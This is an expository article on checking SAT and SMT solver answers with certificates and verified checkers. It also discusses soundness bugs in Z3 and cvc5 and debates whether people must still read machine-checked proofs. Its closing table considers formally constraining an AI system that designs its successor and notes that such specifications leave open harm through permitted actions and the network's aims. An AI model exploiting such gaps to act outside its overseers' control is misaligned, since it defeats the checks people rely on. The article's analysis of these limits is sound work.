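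Philipp compared these tools with two LRAT checkers that AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, had written and proved correct. He reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. The Isabelle specification for LRAT has 26 lines, but the faster checker, written in Rust, has its own 276-line version. In one test, both checkers rejected all roughly 3,200 invalid cases.

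### The Pythagorean triples proof and the cost of checking

For n = 7825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and ran solvers on 800 processor cores for about two days. They checked the resulting DRAT proof and published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could reconstruct it.

Their checker had no correctness proof, so *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a checker proved correct in Coq. Solving took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof to a format with hints took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The proof with hints filled 389 terabytes.

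Checking took five times as long as solving in that case, but it has since become much faster. The solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT directly, which avoids the conversion. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof is now faster than solving the formula with CaDiCaL. A checker can also be proved correct and still be fast. In Philipp's tests, the Rust checker was as fast as lrat-trim on one processor thread and about eight times as fast as cake_lpr. These are rough timings from one busy laptop, and the guarantee for Philipp's checker depends on the Rust compiler, whereas cake_lpr's guarantee covers its machine code.

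A checker can also read the proof while the solver is still writing it. *Happy Ending* (2024) used this method to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Sending CaDiCaL's proof straight to cake_lpr added little time and avoided storing huge files. SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) announces similar live checking for solvers that run on many machines at once.

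If nobody stores the certificate, however, a sceptic must solve the problem again. Even a published certificate can become unavailable. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, reports that the link to the 68-gigabyte Pythagorean archive did not work in August 2026.

### Counting arguments and VeriPB

DRAT certificates can be very awkward for arguments that count. Suppose someone claims to have put three pigeons, A, B and C, into two holes with at most one pigeon in each. Let a₁ be 1 if pigeon A is in hole 1 and 0 otherwise, and define the other variables in the same way. No two pigeons can share hole 1, so:

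a₁ + b₁ ≤ 1, a₁ + c₁ ≤ 1, b₁ + c₁ ≤ 1

Adding these gives 2(a₁ + b₁ + c₁) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a₁ + b₁ + c₁ ≤ 1.5, and since the sum is a whole number, it is at most 1. The same argument applies to hole 2, so the two holes contain at most two pigeons. This contradicts the requirement that each of the three pigeons has a hole.

Such reasoning with sums and rounding is called cutting planes. The proof stays short as the number of pigeons grows, whereas ordinary resolution, which only combines pairs of clauses, needs exponentially many steps. DRAT is stronger than resolution because it can introduce new variables, and researchers have translated some counting arguments into clauses efficiently. But Szeider (2026) notes in *PBLean* that nobody knows whether this can always be done efficiently.

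VeriPB is the name of both a certificate format and its checker. The format allows cutting planes directly and also suits parity arguments and arguments that exploit symmetry. The checker can translate a solver's certificate into a simpler form with only eight kinds of rules. CakePB, a checker proved correct in HOL4, can then verify the translated certificate. According to CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, the 2026 competition for solvers of such numerical constraints requires VeriPB certificates in its certificate tracks.

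### Wrong answers and the rules of the SAT Competition

Fuzzing showed early on that solvers' answers need checking. In 2010, Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere tested SAT solvers on randomly generated formulas and found crashes, invalid assignments and wrong answers about satisfiability. If two solvers disagree, a valid assignment from one proves that the other is wrong to report "unsatisfiable". But if every solver wrongly reports "unsatisfiable", comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

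The SAT Competition, in which developers compare their solvers, had this weakness too. In 2009, the organizers checked the assignments that solvers returned, but accepted an answer of "unsatisfiable" unless another solver had found a solution. They warned on the results page, *SAT 2009 Competition*, that an "UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable."

A compiler bug can make a solver give wrong answers even when the solver's source code is correct. In *Could someone tell me what is wrong here?* (January 2011), Máté Soós, who develops the solver CryptoMiniSat, asked for help with a fault that several people had triggered in a program of more than 13,000 lines. He presented a 101-line example that should print "success". It did so without optimization, but printed "failure" when GCC 4.5.1 optimized it. The organizers of the SAT Competition (2013) warned that the same bug could make the solver MiniSat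 and its derivatives report "unsatisfiable" for satisfiable formulas, and they installed a newer GCC.

A certificate would have exposed this error, whereas a correctness proof for MiniSat's source code would not have prevented it. A satisfiable formula has no valid refutation, so a sound checker must reject any refutation the miscompiled solver writes for one.

The 2013 SAT Competition had special tracks that required certificates, and all the participants chose formats based on RUP. The 2014 competition accepted only DRAT in its certified tracks. By 2026, every solver in the main track had to write a certificate whenever it reported "unsatisfiable". SAT Competition's *Output Format* lets entrants choose among proof checkers, including cake_lpr and CakePB. A single wrong answer or certificate disqualifies the solver, according to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for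 SAT solvers*. The other tracks require assignments for satisfiable formulas but no certificates for unsatisfiable ones.

### Whether the clauses encode the original question

A certificate shows that a particular list of clauses is unsatisfiable. Whether this answers the original question depends on the program that wrote the clauses. For the Pythagorean problem, the variable xᵢ is true if the number i is in the first part and false if it is in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses:

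x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅
¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅

These clauses prevent all three numbers from being in the same part. The formula for n = 7825 has 18,944 such clauses.

Suppose the program instead required every two numbers in a triple to be in different parts. Two of the numbers 3, 4 and 5 must share a part, so the formula would be unsatisfiable even for n = 5. The solver could write a valid certificate and cake_lpr would accept it, although the numbers from 1 to 5 are easy to divide correctly. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* therefore claims only that it has verified the Pythagorean result if the encoding is correct.

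A proof assistant can close this gap. In his work on streaming, Szeider writes the encoding as a function in Lean and proves that if its output is unsatisfiable, the mathematical claim is true. His tool, lrat-catcher, then checks the solver's certificate and produces a Lean theorem stating that this exact formula is unsatisfiable. Together the two theorems prove the original claim. If an error in the encoding means that unsatisfiability no longer implies the claim, the first proof fails. A person still has to read the final statement, as with any Lean theorem.

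Szeider used this method to prove, among other results, that 18 is the smallest number of people that must include four who all know one another or four who are all strangers. He also solved the hexagon problem again and passed 174 terabytes of certificates through Lean without storing them. In an earlier formalization of the hexagon result, other researchers had proved the encoding in Lean but recorded cake_lpr's answers as axioms. Unverified code connected each answer to the statement of its axiom.

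### How bv_decide uses a SAT solver

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic applies the same idea to facts about fixed-width binary numbers. According to Lean's documentation, it works roughly as follows:

1. It assumes that the claim is false and simplifies the assumptions.
2. A procedure proved correct in Lean turns the arithmetic into a circuit that works on single bits.
3. The tactic converts the circuit into clauses and gives them to CaDiCaL.
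4. If CaDiCaL finds an assignment, the tactic stops and shows it as a counterexample. Otherwise CaDiCaL writes an LRAT certificate.
5. A checker proved correct in Lean checks the certificate.
6. The tactic combines these results into a proof of the original claim.

If the claim that x + x is even for every 8-bit number x were false, the last bit of the sum, s, would be 1 for some x, which gives the clause s. In binary addition, the last bit of a sum is 1 exactly when the last bits of the two numbers differ. Here both numbers end in the same bit, b, so the circuit gives the clauses ¬s ∨ b and ¬s ∨ ¬b. Unit propagation makes s true, then b true, which makes the last clause false.

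Users of `bv_decide` have to trust Lean's kernel, its standard axioms and, as with `native_decide`, Lean's compiler and runtime, since the certificate checker runs as compiled code. They don't have to trust the encoding, and they have to trust the SAT solver, CaDiCaL, only if they turn on a debugging option that skips the certificate check.

Turning every step of a certificate into a proof term for the kernel avoids trusting the compiler, but it quickly becomes impractical as certificates grow. Szeider compared this method with a compiled checker in *PBLean*, which imports VeriPB certificates into Lean. For a certificate of 233 lines, building the proof term took 20 seconds, while the compiled checker took less than one second. For a certificate of 554 lines, the proof term was still unfinished after a minute, while the compiled checker took 1.3 seconds.

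## Errors in SMT solvers and the certificates that expose them

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends what a SAT solver does with true-or-false variables to numbers, arrays, text and other data. Each kind of data has a theory that defines its operations. The formulas below have no solution, but only because of what their symbols mean.

| Theory | Unsatisfiable formula |
|---|---|
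| Integer arithmetic | x > 0 and x < 1 |
| Arrays | After storing 5 at position i, reading position i gives 6 |
| Strings | s has length 2 and begins with "abc" |
| Bit vectors (fixed-width binary numbers) | x + x is odd |

An SMT solver usually combines a SAT solver with a module for each theory. In the arithmetic example, the SAT solver treats x > 0 and x < 1 as two unrelated variables, p and q, and sets both to true. The arithmetic module finds that no integer satisfies both and adds the clause ¬p ∨ ¬q. The SAT solver then has no assignment left and reports "unsatisfiable".

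### Why program verifiers inherit solver errors

The program verifiers Dafny, F* and Verus check a program against a specification written alongside it. Verus works on Rust programs, while Dafny and F* have their own languages. All three use an SMT solver, usually Z3, for most of the proving.

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list a. The function goes through the list and raises its bound u whenever it finds a larger element. The programmer states that when the function reaches position i, u is at least as large as every earlier element. Verus must show that this statement remains true after the step, when the new bound u′ is the larger of u and a[i].

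Verus uses the solver to search for a counterexample, a position j ≤ i with a[j] > u′. If j < i, then a[j] ≤ u ≤ u′. If j = i, then a[j] = a[i] ≤ u′. No counterexample exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and Verus accepts the step. The actual query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus includes axioms about lists and other standard types.

Suppose the programmer had mistyped the comparison, so that the function kept the smaller number. Starting from 0, it would return 0 for the list [5]. The query would now have a solution, but if a bug made the solver return "unsatisfiable", Verus would report that it had proved a false property. A wrong "satisfiable" is less harmful, because it makes Verus reject a correct program, and the programmer will notice.

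These verifiers have no small kernel that checks the solver's reasoning, so the whole solver is part of the trusted computing base. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the other main solver for this work. Z3 is more than a hundred times the size of nanoda.

### How fuzzers know the right answer

A fuzzer can generate millions of formulas, but it needs a way to detect wrong answers. The simplest way is to compare solvers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) presents OpFuzz, which takes an existing formula and replaces its operators with others that accept the same types of data. For example, x + 1 > y might become x − 1 ≤ y. Nobody knows in advance whether the new formula has a solution, so the tester runs it through two solvers and compares their answers.

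As with SAT solvers, if one SMT solver finds a valid assignment for a formula that another reports as "unsatisfiable", the second solver is wrong. Comparing solvers doesn't reveal an error that both make, and it is hard to do for a theory that only one of them supports.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, avoid the need for a second solver by building formulas whose answer they know. They start with two formulas that each have a solution, such as these:

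x > 0 ∧ x > 1
y < 0 ∧ y < 1

The fusion then takes three steps:

1. Join the formulas with "and", which gives x > 0 ∧ x > 1 ∧ y < 0 ∧ y < 1.
2. Introduce a new variable z to stand for x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x.
3. Replace some occurrences of x and y accordingly, which gives x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1 ∧ z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1.

The result must have a solution. The original formulas hold for x = 2 and y = −1, so z should be 1. Then z − y is 2 and z − x is −1, the values of x and y, so all four conditions hold. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug. Longer formulas fused this way can mix operations that the solver's developers never tested together.

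Replacing one occurrence of a variable in an unsatisfiable formula can make the formula satisfiable. For example, replacing the second x in x > 0 ∧ x < 0 with z − y gives x > 0 ∧ z − y < 0, which has the solution x = 1, y = 1, z = 0. Winterer and colleagues therefore add the equation z = x + y to the fused formula, which forces z − y to equal x.

### Soundness bugs in Z3 and cvc5

Until 2019, users had little reason to doubt Z3 or CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) sums up five years of testing that changed this. The table also includes a later fuzzer, Once4All.

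| Campaign | Bugs | Soundness bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion, first four months | 45 | 29 | 64% |
| Changing operators, in total | 1,254 | 312 | 25% |
| All methods, 2019 to 2024, Z3 | 1,273 | 395 | 31% |
| All methods, 2019 to 2024, CVC4 and cvc5 | 552 | 88 | 16% |
| Once4All, 2025, Z3 and cvc5 | 45 | 4 | 9% |

The falling share does not show that the solvers have improved, because semantic fusion is designed to expose wrong answers, whereas 35 of Once4All's 45 bugs were crashes. The counts also overstate the danger to program verifiers, because they include wrong "satisfiable" answers. Of the 483 soundness bugs from the five-year campaign, 286 occurred with the solvers' default settings. Winterer also tested many releases of both solvers on formulas enumerated in increasing order of size, and the results suggest that recent versions make fewer errors.

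*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) uses a language model to test newer parts of the solvers. Earlier researchers had used models to write test formulas directly, but about half of the formulas were invalid. *Once4All* instead gives GPT-4 the documentation for each theory and has it write a program that generates expressions. The fuzzer then inserts these expressions into formulas that triggered bugs in the past, without using the model again.

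Once4All's test formulas, about ten million in all, exposed 45 distinct bugs, and developers confirmed 43 of them. Eleven involved new theories or theories specific to one solver, which earlier fuzzers could not test. Three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old. Even so, in a 24-hour comparison with default settings, Once4All executed less than half of each solver's lines of code.

The AI agents that built Philipp's verified SAT checkers also tested SMT solvers in 2026. They found that Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for a query seeking a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. Verus never uses Z3's theory of finite sets, so this bug could not have affected its proofs.

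### A misplaced check in cvc5

In other cases, a verifier depends on the faulty part of the solver. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one such case, which affected tools for zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let people show that a claim about some data is true without revealing the data. Programs for such proofs become equations over a finite field, in this case the integers modulo a 77-digit prime. For example, the equation w(w − 1) = 0 forces w to be 0 or 1.

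cvc5 has a shortcut for numbers written in binary. Two bits b₀ and b₁ represent the number b₀ + 2b₁, which is at most 3. If the other equations imply that b₀ + 2b₁ = 4, the solver can stop and answer "unsatisfiable". But cvc5 applied this rule without first checking that the variables were bits. Given only the equation w₁ + 2w₀ = 4, it answered "unsatisfiable", although w₁ = 4 and w₀ = 0 is a solution.

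A verifier uses cvc5 to check whether any input breaks the required property. A single such equation could make the whole query appear unsatisfiable, and the verifier would then approve a faulty program. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier, NAVe, and the open-source version of another verifier, Picus, uses the same part of cvc5. Some financial systems built on zero-knowledge proofs protect hundreds of millions of dollars, though TBTL does not report that any deployed program wrongly passed. The code already tested whether the variables were bits, but the test came just after the faulty rule. On 27 February 2026, cvc5's developers merged a fix that moved six lines.

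### What an SMT certificate contains

A sound checker would have rejected any certificate for cvc5's wrong answer. An SMT certificate needs the same kind of clause reasoning as a SAT certificate, and it must also justify every clause that a theory module adds.

Checking an arithmetic certificate can be simple. Suppose the solver's arithmetic module reports that 2x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2 cannot all be true. The certificate can list a multiplier for each inequality, here 1, 2 and 1. Doubling x ≥ 1 and adding y ≥ 2 gives 2x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts 2x + y ≤ 3. The checker only has to multiply and add, however long the solver took to find the multipliers.

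Other steps are harder to record. In the proof about the upper bound, the solver applies a statement about all earlier positions to one particular j, and the certificate must record which j. Solvers also simplify a formula before searching. A wrong simplification can remove a solution, so a complete certificate has to include a justification for every simplification.

cvc5 can write certificates in several formats. One is Alethe, in which each step gives a clause, the name of a rule and the earlier steps it uses. *PICID* (2025), which uses Alethe to check the verification of neural networks, gives the example of a rule called `ite1`. From "if A then B else C", this rule derives A ∨ C, since C must hold whenever A is false. Like a SAT certificate, an Alethe proof ends with the empty clause.

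Another of cvc5's formats, the cooperating proof calculus (CPC), supports more theories than Alethe. Its rules are written in Eunoia, a language for defining proof rules, rather than built into a checker. A program called Ethos reads these definitions along with the certificate. An unsound definition could therefore lead Ethos to accept an invalid proof, even if Ethos had no bugs.

### Checkers and proof assistants

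Users can run a certificate through a separate checker or have a proof assistant rebuild the argument as a theorem of its own logic.

| Tool | What it checks | What users trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ethos | CPC certificates | Ethos, written in C++, and the Eunoia definitions |
| Carcara | Alethe certificates | Carcara, written in Rust and not proved correct |
| Reconstruction in Isabelle | Alethe certificates | Isabelle's kernel |
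| SMTCoq | Certificates from some older solvers | Rocq, in which its developers proved the checker correct |
| Lean-SMT | cvc5's certificates | Lean's kernel |

Philipp points out that Carcara also skips some steps. Isabelle is stricter, and Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues report that it can now act as an independent checker for problems in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. *Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)* (2016) explains that SMTCoq first converts a solver's certificate into its own format. Nobody has to prove this conversion correct. The drawback of a fixed, proved checker is that solvers keep changing. For the solver veriT, SMTCoq accepts certificates only from versions up to 2016.

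*Lean-SMT* (2025) compares several of these tools. Ethos verified 98 per cent of about 21,500 certificates from cvc5. Lean-SMT usually took less than ten times as long as Ethos to check a certificate, a modest slowdown in return for relying on Lean's kernel. Both tools check every step that cvc5 justifies, but cvc5 occasionally leaves a step unjustified. Such a step is called a hole, and the certificate does not establish the answer unless someone fills it.

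Adding certificates to a solver can be harder than writing the solver. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a single-theory SMT solver that solved nearly as many problems as Z3 and cvc5. Getting the solver to produce proofs that Lean accepts took considerable human guidance, and the proofs still failed on some problems.

### The cost for program verifiers

Despite these tools, program verifiers do not check their solvers' certificates, according to Shah and colleagues. One reason is that producing certificates slows solvers down and can require developers to switch off optimizations. Shah and colleagues measured how many queries each solver could answer within 60 seconds.

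| Source of queries | Z3 without certificates | Z3 with certificates | cvc5 with certificates | Sundance with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus, newer projects | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

When Z3 has to produce certificates, it loses almost none of the F* queries but nearly a third of the Dafny queries. The comparison between solvers favours Z3, since every query comes from a project whose programmers had already verified it with Z3 and would have rewritten any program that Z3 could not handle. The tests also leave out queries that Sundance does not support, such as those with bit vectors or strings. These queries made up 3 to 9 per cent of each group in the table. Z3's certificates are less useful than cvc5's because they have large steps and do not cover all of Z3's theories.

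Sundance, a new solver that Shah and colleagues wrote for program verifiers, has 13,612 lines of code and writes a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer. The certificates use eDRAT, a format from *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) that adds theory clauses to the DRAT format for SAT solvers. Sundance records each clause as it appears, so writing the certificate adds very little overhead. In the tests, every certificate passed its check except one, whose check ran out of time.

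That result is not fully independent, because the checker can pass theory clauses to other SMT solvers, and a bug in one of those could let a false clause through. Each clause is a much smaller problem than the original query, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The eDRAT format also cannot express how a solver simplified its input. Sundance does little simplification, but its certificates begin with clauses it has already derived from the input file.

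### Testing the solver or checking each answer

Fuzzing benefits everyone who uses a solver and does not slow down queries, but it does not show how many bugs remain. If a solver gives no wrong answers on ten million randomly generated formulas, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it errs on fewer than about three in ten million formulas generated the same way. A Verus query with 6,000 lines of axioms is not generated that way, so this figure does not apply to it. Testing every formula from the smallest upwards, as Winterer did, gives firmer results, but only up to the largest size tested.

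A complete certificate supports one answer regardless of how many bugs the solver has. Philipp's agents showed that such certificates are possible for Verus by extending Z3 to write detailed ones. Two proved checkers, one from Isabelle and one written in Rust, accepted the certificates for 3,710 of 3,726 queries. The other 16 involved bit vectors, and a separate proved procedure confirmed them. Checking everything took about as long as Verus's own verification. However, the queries came from the project's three checkers and 17 example programs, many of them small, so other Verus programs may well need steps that the format lacks. The format does not support strings, for example. The checkers reject any certificate with a hole in a needed step.

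A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. An SMT-LIB file can add a condition and later remove it. If a file states x > 0, adds x < 0, removes it, and then asks for a solution, the answer should be "satisfiable". Philipp found that Sundance ignored the command to remove conditions, so it would answer "unsatisfiable" and write a valid refutation of x > 0 ∧ x < 0. His SAT checker accepted a certificate of this kind. Sundance's developers plan to fix the fault. Philipp's SMT checkers avoid accepting such certificates by reading the input file themselves and confirming that each assumption in the certificate is still in force.

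Errors can also arise in the translation that produces the solver's input. Philipp's agents validated the last stage of Verus's translation from Rust into SMT queries, but not the earlier stages, where he knows of three soundness bugs. Two of them let through recursive types that break the rule against types like Bad, from which one can prove False. Each bug allows an ordinary Rust program to pass verification with a false specification. Z3 correctly reports that the resulting query is unsatisfiable, and the certificate for its answer is valid, so neither fuzzing Z3 nor checking the certificate would reveal the bug.

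## What people must still understand

Once a trusted checker has accepted a proof, it is tempting to say that nobody needs to read it. The argument has four steps:

1. The checker accepts only what follows from the axioms.
2. It has accepted a proof of the statement S.
3. So S is true.
4. So people can rely on S.

Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, applies this reasoning to journals. He quotes de Bruijn's 1991 remark that referees of such papers "need not bother about correctness" and can concentrate on whether the work is interesting and new. Bernstein also found the extra work bearable. The formal proofs took him a few weeks for each of four papers, and the rest of the work on all four took about a year.

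If the checker accepts a proof of a statement S and has no relevant bug, S follows from the axioms. But people can rely on S only if it is the claim they need. If S describes a program or a machine, the assumptions in S must also hold where people use that program or machine.

### Two disproofs of one conjecture

Erdős's unit-distance conjecture says that for some constant C and all large enough n, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. OpenAI's counterexample of May 2026 exceeds this limit, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ greater than 0. Levent Alpöge then wrote a one-page disproof with a weaker result, that for every C there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs.

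Both results refute the conjecture, and both have Lean proofs. But the gain in Alpöge's theorem, C/log log n, shrinks towards 0 as n grows. With C = 1, it is about 0.18 when n is 10¹⁰⁰ and about 0.07 when n is 10 to the power of a million. Someone whose argument needs a fixed gain cannot use this theorem. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Alpöge's version is weaker, but the checker would output the same "accepted" for either.

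The definition of "distance" matters too. Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that the formal statement uses ordinary straight-line distance. For points written as pairs of real numbers, Lean's default distance is instead the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Under that definition, if half of n points lie on the left side of a unit square and half on the right, all n²/4 left-right pairs are at distance 1, because their horizontal gap is 1 and their vertical gap is at most 1. This would make the conjecture false, and a kernel would accept the proof, even though it has nothing to do with Erdős's question.

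### Whether a proof has to persuade people

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that people come to believe a proof because mathematicians explain it to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in new fields. They said nobody does this with the proof of a program, because it is thousands of dull lines long, and predicted that such proofs would never increase anyone's confidence in software.

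One of their own examples suggests that discussion among experts doesn't always find an error. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group began to reconsider only when a third group's proof supported the Americans. Because the results contradicted each other, at least one of the first two proofs was wrong and could not have passed a proof checker.

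Long use does not reliably expose errors either. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2024) describes a theorem about complex functions that Noel Baker published in 1970. About half a century later, Duval noticed a flaw in the proof. Rempe and Sixsmith then showed that Baker's method could not be repaired, because a key step fails even for the simple function eᶻ + z. By then other mathematicians had built on the theorem, and several had adapted the faulty method for their own papers. It is again an open question whether Baker's main result is true.

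De Millo and colleagues were more convincing about specifications. Requirements start out as informal wishes, so no formal proof can cover the step from them to the specification. Real specifications can also be long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Programs also keep changing, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that the proof of one version would help with the next.

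W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979). He agreed that nobody can prove what users want, but he separated program correctness (whether the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (whether the specification is what the users wanted) and said that software needs both. A proved program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. Maurer also argued that a proof has parts, as a program does, so when a program changes, the proof of any unchanged subroutine remains valid.

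seL4's history supports both sides of the argument about changes. The proofs of local changes took little time, but one small new feature took far longer than its size suggested, because it broke assumptions behind many other operations.

Joshua Turner objected in another letter that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the one it describes, so a verifier could show only that two encodings agree. He was wrong about the length in many cases. A specification for sorting need not describe how to sort, and Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. His claim is closer to the truth for seL4, whose abstract specification is shorter than its C code but still runs to thousands of lines. He was right that agreement between two formal texts does not show that either expresses what the customer meant.

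A third correspondent, Richard Hill, thought wrong specifications were the more urgent problem. He cited a survey of 69 organizations whose staff spent 48 per cent of their hours maintaining and improving existing systems. Only 17 per cent of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40 per cent went on improvements that users had asked for. Proving that the original programs met their specifications would have saved little of the time spent on improvements.

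Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, looked back at the dispute after thirty years. They accepted that people work together to develop proofs and programs, and argued that formal checking can help them do it. They also answered the complaint that formal proofs are impossibly long. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that proving one of Ramanujan's conjectures from set theory and elementary analysis would take 2,000 pages. A checker can use theorems it has already checked, so it does not need to start from the beginning each time.

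The 1979 prediction was wrong. Aircraft engineers use CompCert although very few people have read its proofs, and Csmith found no bugs in the proved passes, which gives the engineers independent evidence that the proofs are worth something. The social process continues, but people now apply it to the checkers, the libraries and the specifications. For example, people trust Mathlib's definition of a prime number because many have used it and would have noticed if it were wrong.

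### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove theorems about it. A running program is part of a physical process, and Fetzer argued that no deduction can guarantee what such a process will do. He concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory.

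Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that it is strictly impossible to prove anything about a running program. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the program prints 7 or does not print 7", every running program meets it, and the proof takes one step. However, this specification rules nothing out, so the example does not help anyone who needs to know whether a particular machine will work.

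Barwise gives a more useful answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). In all applied mathematics, people prove theorems about a model and trust them as far as the model fits the world. He calls confusing the model with the world the Fallacy of Identification. He thinks models of computers are better than most, because people understand quite well how programs cause machines to act. If Fetzer's objection ruled out program verification, it would also rule out using mathematics to build bridges.

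The crash that seL4's developers fixed on 32-bit Arm in 2026 fits Barwise's description. The theorem was true of the model, but the model treated cache operations as harmless. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that seL4's developers still test the unproved code, the unverified configurations, the running time, and how seL4 works with other software. They also test proved code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which checks the specification that the proof takes for granted.

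### Truth without understanding

Mathematicians also read proofs to gain understanding. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that understanding is what they really want, and he rejected the idea that mathematical progress consists of proving theorems. He thought the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. In his view, few seriously doubted the result.

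*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that Thurston was also defending himself. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him for announcing a major result about three-dimensional spaces with hints instead of a full published proof. They thought this had blocked other researchers. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they replied that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston might get all the understanding he needed through informal channels, but should not assume that others could.

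Thurston had supplied insight without a complete proof. The complete proofs that AI systems now produce meet Jaffe and Quinn's demand for reliability, but they offer little insight and so don't meet Thurston's demand for understanding. The algebraist Efim Zelmanov, one of Bayer's co-authors, says that if a computer confirmed a proof in which he could see no big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as if nothing had happened. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls machine output the residue of mathematical work, not its product.

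Formal checking can now also come before people understand a proof. In 1979 Maurer expected it to come last, after people had understood a theorem and its proof informally. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) similarly starts from the gut feeling that a claim is true and asks how to make proofs based on such feelings reliable. But when Buzzard received the counterexample to Grothendieck's question, he had the Lean version checked before he had read any argument for it.

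How much someone needs to understand why a proof works depends on why they want the theorem. The user of a compression library needs the original data back and can ignore why the proof works, but a mathematician who hopes to solve the next problem usually needs to understand it.

### What a checker replaces

Reading a proof can do at least four things for the reader, and a checker takes over only part of this.

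| What reading can provide | Does a checker provide it? |
|---|---|
| Detection of invalid steps | Yes, usually better than a reader |
| An explanation of why the statement is true | No |
| Material for later work | It certifies the theorem for reuse, but does not explain the method |
| A warning that the question was wrong | Only in special cases |

In a post on the Xena Project blog, Buzzard describes a mistake that he missed and a machine caught. He had AI models write an account of some algebra he needed for his Fermat project, and he read it through. A tool from a group called Logos then found a counterexample to one of the claims in the account. Buzzard is wary of human checking in general. When OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, mathematicians had vouched for it, but he wrote that he trusted only a few of them and that his first question was whether a Lean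 version existed.

People still do most of the explaining. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI's construction uses CM fields. Two points in the plane, treated as complex numbers, are 1 apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Each number in a CM field has several images in the plane, and the construction needs many differences to stay small in all of them. A number in the field that has absolute value 1 in one image has absolute value 1 in every image, so the unit differences stay small automatically. The kernel's output includes no such explanation. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) also tries to explain where the idea came from.

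Formal proofs make some kinds of reuse much easier. Buzzard realized that the full Lean proof of the unit-distance counterexample included hard theorems from class field theory, a large branch of number theory. A year earlier, he had thought that formalizing the general theory was a fantasy. Anyone can now cite those theorems in another Lean proof, even though he found some of the code horrible. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the argument to a different problem has to understand it first.

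Reading a proof can also reveal that the question was badly posed. Someone who reads the trivial solution to the original version of Erdős problem 728 will suspect the wording, whereas a kernel accepts the proof. Software can catch some related faults, for example by proving that a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. It is harder to judge whether a short proof comes from a clever idea or from a mistake in the question. When Buzzard told colleagues about the Grothendieck counterexample, one of them took its simplicity to mean that people had never thought hard about the problem, although Buzzard had once spent a week on it.

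### AI systems that design AI systems

Suppose an AI system designs its successor, writing the program that trains it, the compiler for that program, and the rules that limit what the successor may do. People could demand proofs for much of this code without reading it.

| Part of the design | What people can specify today | What the specification leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The compiled program does only what its source code allows | Whether the source code does the right thing |
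| Operating-system kernel | One program cannot change another's memory without permission | Attacks through hardware that the model omits |
| Numerical code | The result is within a stated distance of the exact answer | Whether the calculation is useful |
| Access rules | The system cannot write certain files or send data without approval | Harm that it does through permitted actions |
| The trained network's aims | No accepted formal statement | Whether the aims are acceptable |

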